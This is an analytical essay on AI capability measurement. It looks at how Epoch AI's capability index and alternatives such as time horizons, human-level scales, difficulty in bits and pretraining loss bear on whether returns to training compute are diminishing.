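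New benchmarks don't fix this immediately, because the fit tends to overestimate their difficulty at first. Suppose a test's true difficulty is 170 but the fit puts it at 175. Judging by that test alone, a model that scores 50% on it would look five points more capable than it is. Scores on other tests would normally reduce this error, but they do little if they are all close to 100%. The error would make recent progress look too fast and could hide diminishing returns until more models had scored in the middle of the new test's range.

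Faulty answer keys have the opposite effect, making the strongest models look weaker than they are. The Bayesian version limits this error by giving less weight to tests with many unexpected results. But if most of the tests that can still distinguish the best models had hidden score ceilings, the index would level off too, which would look like diminishing returns.

### Scores of 100%

Epoch AI clips perfect scores to 0.999 in the Bayesian version of the index, and Tim H reported that the index is sensitive to this choice.

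Such sensitivity can arise from a single perfect score. Suppose a model answers every question correctly on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a noise level of 0.1. In fitting the model's capability, the analyst compares expected scores of 95% and 99%, which are about eight points of capability apart. The table shows how strongly the beta distribution favours 99%, depending on how the analyst records the perfect score.

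| Perfect score recorded as | Times as likely if the expected score is 99% rather than 95% |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 9 |
| 0.9999 | 83 |

The model gave the same answers in every row, but its perfect score gives no reason to prefer the higher capability with 0.99 and a very strong reason with 0.9999. The formula depends on the logarithm of the distance from 100%, so each extra 9 multiplies the evidence by about the same factor.

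Perfect scores are most common among the newest models, so clipping these scores closer to 100% would tend to raise the top of the scale and could hide diminishing returns, while clipping them further from 100% would tend to lower the top and could make returns appear to diminish when they don't. The effect on the whole index is harder to predict because the fit also adjusts each benchmark's slope and noise level, and Epoch AI then rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 keep their scores.

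Epoch AI raises scores of 0% to 0.001, which creates the same problem in reverse. A smaller value would lower the estimated capability of weak models or raise the estimated difficulty of a hard test. This matters most for new benchmarks on which many models score 0%.

Epoch AI's entry rule provides some protection. It requires four scores between 10% and 90%, which don't depend on clipping and help to constrain a model's estimate, though less so if they come from shallow or noisy benchmarks. But the rule doesn't limit how many perfect scores a model can have, and the best models will get more of them until harder tests replace the ones they have solved.

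## Are equal steps on the index equal gains in capability?

A gain of nine index points for every tenfold increase in compute means constant returns only if a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Such a scale is called an interval scale. Temperature in Celsius is an example, since heating a litre of water from 20 to 30 degrees takes about as much energy as heating it from 70 to 80. If the index is not an interval scale, capability gains could be shrinking or growing even while the gain in points stays steady.

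Epoch AI says that the ECI is linear and that, in theory, a 10-point jump should be as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

The index's formula makes equal steps equivalent in one exact sense. A gain of ten points multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, whatever its starting point. The factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. A model that goes from 1% to 8% on ARC-AGI therefore gains as many points as one that goes from 92% to 99%. We can't tell from benchmark scores whether those two improvements are equally large in any other sense.

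### Bending the scale

Critics of benchmark charts object that the vertical axis has no natural unit. Test makers decide which tasks to include and how to weight them, and these choices stretch some parts of the range and compress others. If 60 tasks on a test all depend on one skill, a model that acquires that skill will seem to leap ahead.

Stitching removes part of this distortion. A benchmark whose tasks are bunched around one difficulty gets a steep slope, so a big jump in its score counts as a modest gain on the index. But this correction depends on the shape of the curve that links scores to capability, and Ho and colleagues assumed that shape.

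The index uses a logistic curve because its developers supposed that scores rise roughly linearly with capability until a test becomes too easy or too hard, and the logistic curve is a smooth version of this. They also note that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. This second reason makes the index weaker evidence about returns. If scores follow a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute, and an analyst assumes that they also follow one in capability, then capability has to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. The fit uses no compute data, but the choice of curve partly builds in constant returns.

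The next table compares the index with two other scales, using five imaginary models. Each model uses ten times as much compute as the one before and scores 10 points higher on the index. On the stretched scale, each of these steps is 25% longer than the one below it, and on the squeezed scale, each is 20% shorter. Both scales keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Relative compute | Expected ARC-AGI score | Index | Stretched scale | Squeezed scale |
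|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 120 | 122.9 | 116.1 |
| 10 | 4% | 130 | 130.0 | 130.0 |
| 100 | 25% | 140 | 138.9 | 141.1 |
| 1,000 | 72% | 150 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 160 | 163.9 | 157.1 |

Each tenfold increase adds the same number of points on the index. On the stretched scale, the gain per tenfold increase nearly doubles, from 7.1 points to 13.9, and on the squeezed scale it falls from 13.9 to 7.1. All three scales give the same expected scores on every benchmark, including ARC-AGI, as long as the analyst reshapes the curves to match the scale.

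The bent curves needn't be more complicated than the original ones. On the stretched scale, let x be a model's capability minus 94.4, and let d be the benchmark's difficulty minus 94.4. The expected score is then

score = xᵐ / (xᵐ + dᵐ)

where m is 9.4 for ARC-AGI. The benchmark's difficulty on this scale is 144.6, so d is 50.2. For a model at 150, x is 55.6 and the formula gives 72%, as before. Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory, used the same kind of transformation in his 1980 textbook *Applications of Item Response Theory to Practical Testing Problems*. He saw no firm basis for preferring the original scale.

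More benchmark results can't show whether equal steps on the index are equal gains in capability, because any scores that fit one version of the index fit the other equally well. Epoch AI uses two anchor models to fix the index's shift and stretch, but this choice doesn't affect whether two steps are equal, since it changes every step by the same factor.

Some psychometricians claim that the simplest form of item response theory, in which all questions have the same slope, measures ability in equal units. On the logistic scale, the questions' curves have identical shapes and differ only in position, and a nonlinear rescaling would make their shapes differ. This argument doesn't apply to the ECI because its benchmarks have very different slopes.

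A bend this large can change whether returns appear to fall with scale in real models. On the index, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points in the first LLaMA family and 8 in Llama 3.1. On the stretched scale, it adds about 5 points in both, because the Llama 3.1 models are higher up, where each index point counts for more.

The frontier trend is just as sensitive to the choice of scale. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the record score rose by just under 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Between those two periods, the pace rises from 16 to 21 points a year on the stretched scale and falls from 14 to 10 on the squeezed scale.

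Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every benchmark result depends on a theory of what capability is, and that evaluators should state theirs. Item response theory is one such theory. Another describes a test-taker by the set of separate skills it has mastered. For example, working out 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. Under that theory there might be no continuous scale, and an analyst would measure returns by counting the new skills that each tenfold increase in compute brings. Jo and Wilson consider none of the theories strictly better than the others.

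### The dispute in school testing

Schools faced this problem decades ago. American test publishers link the tests for successive grades through shared questions, much as Epoch AI links benchmarks through shared models. They report all pupils' scores on one "vertical scale", on which older children seem to learn less each year than younger ones.

*Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research* (Carolyn Hill and colleagues, 2008) averages the yearly gains on seven national reading tests. Pupils gained 1.52 standard deviations between kindergarten and first grade, 0.40 between fourth and fifth, and 0.06 between eleventh and twelfth. Older pupils may really improve more slowly at reading, but a point near the top of the scale may also represent more learning than one near the bottom.

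H. D. Hoover criticized the newer scales, built with item response theory, in a 1984 paper, *The Most Appropriate Scores for Measuring Educational Development in the Elementary Schools: GE's*. On these scales, growth slowed in the higher grades and the gap between strong and weak pupils narrowed. Hoover found this implausible because it implied that weak pupils were catching up. He preferred grade equivalents (GEs), which report the grade whose typical pupil would get the same score.

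Wendy Yen, who worked for a test publisher, answered in *The Choice of Scale for Educational Measurement* (1986). In her comparison, the spread of pupils' scores shrank with age on scales built with item response theory and grew on scales built by an older method. The choice of method could therefore decide whether weak pupils seemed to catch up or fall behind.

Grade equivalents avoid the apparent slowdown only because one grade is defined as the typical pupil's gain in a year. For the same reason, an AI index measured in "years of frontier progress" could never show the frontier slowing down, however little the models improved.

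The choice of scale has also affected research on inequality. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2013) rescaled test scores without changing the order of the children. Plausible rescalings reversed the apparent growth of the reading gap during the first years of school in one American survey and greatly reduced that growth in another.

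### Findings that survive a change of scale

Stretching parts of the index doesn't change the models' order. DeepSeek's V3 would still outscore Llama 3.1 405B, which used more than ten times as much training compute. Stretching also doesn't affect direct comparisons of the compute that two models needed to reach the same capability. It can change Ho and colleagues' main estimate of algorithmic progress, because that estimate relies on the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute.

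The 2024 speed-up is hard to attribute to the index's scale. If points became easier to earn above a certain level, every developer's scores would have started rising faster on reaching it. nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores began rising faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. OpenAI's speed-up began at about 137 on the index, with its first small reasoning model, while Anthropic's best model was already at about 147 when its own speed-up began.

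This argument doesn't help measure returns to compute at the frontier. The largest training runs also produce the highest scores, so a change in returns to compute would look the same as a change in how much capability each index point represents. Telling them apart requires a measure whose unit has a meaning outside the index.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is measured in human working time. Ho and colleagues linked this measure to their scale by fitting a line to about 60% of the models in METR's data and checking it on the rest:

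time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, and 3 hours for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65. The R² for the logarithm of the time horizon is 0.85. Single benchmarks usually have a lower R², with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond and a median of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reaches 0.97, but with only about ten models.

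Within the Llama families, a tenfold increase in compute adds an average of 0.39 units. According to the formula, this multiplies the time horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.39), or about 4.2. The next table starts from GPT-4's capability and applies that rate.

| Relative compute | Capability | Time horizon | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | – |
| 10 | 1.99 | 16 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 100 | 2.38 | 67 minutes | 51 minutes |
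| 1,000 | 2.77 | 282 minutes | 215 minutes |

A straight line on the capability scale corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon measured in minutes. Returns are constant if counted in units of capability or doublings of the time horizon, but rise steeply if counted in minutes.

Constant returns in hours can also appear as sharply diminishing returns on the index. Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour and every tenfold increase in compute adds another hour. The first increase then adds 4.5 ECI points, the second 2.6 and the third 1.9.

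Minutes have a clear meaning and a real zero, so it is clear which quantity is growing, but they don't settle which of these descriptions is right. A company that wants to hand over a two-day job cares about how long a task a model can manage. A forecaster may prefer doublings because their trend has been steadier.

The fourfold increase is an estimate that nobody has confirmed by direct measurement. It combines a slope from three Llama families with a relationship fitted to other models, which came from different companies over several years. The newer models among these used more compute, but they also had better data, reasoning training and more practice with tools. Any of these improvements could have both raised capability and lengthened the time horizon. Two quantities that both rise from year to year will also correlate strongly even if neither depends much on the other.

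Extra pretraining alone might lengthen the time horizon by more or less than the formula predicts. To find out, researchers would have to give METR's tasks to models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Even if the formula were exact, uncertainty about the Llama slopes would make its predictions uncertain. Ten times more compute multiplies the predicted time horizon by 2.8 with Llama 3.1's slope and by 5.5 with Llama 2's.

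Epoch AI says that 5 ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched, and Ho and colleagues' formula implies a similar 4.5 points. The two figures come from overlapping data, so their agreement isn't independent support, and the conversion may have changed since the launch.

### Human levels and written rubrics

Placing people on the same scale is another way to give capability scores meaning. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did this by entering groups of people into the Rosetta Stone fit as if they were AI models.

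| Group | Estimated capability | Distance from domain expert |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | −1.99 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | −1.00 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 0 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | +0.43 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | +1.99 |

The steps from average person to skilled generalist and from generalist to expert are each about one unit, while the step from expert to top performer is about two. If AI systems kept gaining the same number of units per tenfold increase in compute, they would need twice as many tenfold increases for the last step as for either earlier one. Someone who thought of the human levels as evenly spaced would see returns fall by half.

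The estimates are too weak to show that this would happen. Most groups have only two to four scores. The top performers' level depends on a leading GeoBench player and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who each scored 90%. The skilled generalists got 22% on GPQA Diamond, which is slightly worse than guessing.

The lab also had to leave out eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense that people find easy. With all 38 included, the average person scored higher than the experts, partly because the groups had taken different tests.

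Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use a unit based on how rare an ability is. The level of a task is

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed at it. If the base B is 10, one person in ten can do a level 1 task, one in a hundred can do a level 2 task, and so on. Constant returns would mean that each tenfold increase in compute let models do tasks that a fixed fraction as many people could do. Romero and colleagues don't compare their levels with training compute.

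Their data come from international school tests and other studies, none of which represents the whole world, so they use a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done, accounting for differences such as age and education. They also estimate B separately for each ability so that levels are comparable across abilities.

The scale has a natural limit because it is based on how many people can do a task. With a base of 10, a task that only one person in eight billion can do is at level 9.9. Once models can do tasks that no living person can, there is no population to calibrate the scale against.

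Romero and colleagues build on ADeLe, a framework by Zhou and colleagues (2025) in which a language model uses written rubrics to rate each question on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning or attention. Each demand is rated from 0 to 5 or higher. A test-taker's ability on one demand is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Adding new models can change the scores of old ones on the ECI, but it doesn't on ADeLe.

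The unit here is one step of a rubric, and its meaning depends on the rubric. For the demand called volume, most steps represent a tenfold increase in the time a competent person would need, so steady progress in levels again means exponential growth in task length. For knowledge, the steps follow stages of education, and it is a convention to treat the step from high school to undergraduate as equal to the step from undergraduate to graduate.

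Zhou and colleagues found diminishing returns to model size on these scales. This is evidence against constant returns, but model size is only part of training compute, since developers can also train on more text. The evidence also depends on the rubric steps being equal.

### Difficulty in bits

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) defines difficulty without comparing people or ranking models. Each question shows the beginning of a sequence and asks for the next five terms. One sequence begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols in order.

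To measure how hard a sequence is, the method looks for the cheapest hint that lets a small language model continue it correctly. It then calculates

difficulty = bits in the hint + log₂(tokens generated)

The first term measures the information in the hint, so common phrases add fewer bits than unusual ones. The second measures the effort of working out the answer, based on how many tokens the small model produces. If the smallest hint contains 20 bits and the model generates 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is 20 + log₂(1,024) = 30 bits.

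Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the work of a blind search. A program that tried all possible hints, starting with the shortest, would need up to about 2³⁰ steps to solve a 30-bit question and twice as many for a 31-bit question. Ten times more search therefore adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, at every level of difficulty, so even blind search has constant returns per order of magnitude on this scale.

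Twelve models took the test, and each one's ability is the difficulty at which it gets half the questions right. On the 51 questions certified with Qwen3-14B, ability is about 160 bits for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 87 bits for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Blind search gains 3.3 bits for each tenfold increase in steps, so it would need about 10²² times as many steps to cover the 73-bit difference. The two models' training compute can't differ by nearly that much, so training must gain far more than 3.3 bits per tenfold increase in compute over at least part of that range. The comparison doesn't show whether that return stays constant.

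Hernández-Orallo argues that bits form a ratio scale, which has a true zero as well as equal units. When he repeated the measurements with two other small models setting the difficulties, the abilities were nearly proportional to the first set, as lengths in feet are to lengths in metres. Under the weaker Qwen3-8B, for example, they were about 1.46 times as high. This supports a common zero, but the size of a gain in bits still depends on which small model sets the difficulties.

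The test's rankings agree fairly well with the ECI's, with a correlation of 0.76 among the ten models that have both scores. But this correlation compares only the order of the models, so it would be the same if the index compressed the gaps between the best ones. The test also covers only sequences, and Hernández-Orallo leaves its relationship with training compute to future work.

### Pretraining loss

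Pretraining loss has a unit from information theory because, as Pachocki points out, predicting text is equivalent to compressing it. The loss is usually given per token in natural logarithms, in which case lowering it by 0.1 saves about 0.14 bits for every token stored. The saving is the same whether the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.9 or from 0.8 to 0.7.

Equal reductions in a model's loss may not bring equal gains in usefulness. OpenAI measures the loss of its models on its own unpublished code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a further fall of 0.06 to 0.08 from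 0.76 might have much larger consequences.

Scaling laws predict diminishing returns in loss even when training goes as planned, with each tenfold increase in compute producing a reduction about 30% smaller than the one before. The same models could show constant returns on the index and rising returns when measured in minutes of human work.

In recent data, loss and the index can also show progress speeding up at different times. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times faster in February 2026, by 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. The frontier's pace on the ECI had already doubled in 2024, when loss showed no such break, and it didn't rise sevenfold in 2026.

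At the reasoning-era pace of 14 ECI points a year, a 0.1 fall in loss corresponded to about 64 points before February 2026 but only about 9 points afterwards. These figures are rough because they compare one company's loss with the best models from all companies. But if loss tracked capability accurately, this change would mean that the index had become badly compressed at the top and was failing to show rising returns.

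A better explanation is that the index reflects improvements made after pretraining and loss does not. Ivanov estimates that these improvements account for about half of recent progress in open models, and his estimate barely changed whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or mixed data.

However, if a given fall in loss is always worth the same number of index points, and pretraining produced all 14 points gained per year after February 2026, it could have produced only about 2 of the 14 points gained per year before that. For this explanation to hold, pretraining would need to have contributed very little to the frontier for most of the reasoning era.

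METR has suggested that the mismatch may also arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR published this hypothesis in a research note that it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's figures to confirm that pretraining still improves models. The figures do rule out a complete stall. But if gw is right that OpenAI was catching up on delayed scaling, compute may have risen so much in 2026 that loss fell quickly even though each tenfold increase in compute reduced it by less than the one before.
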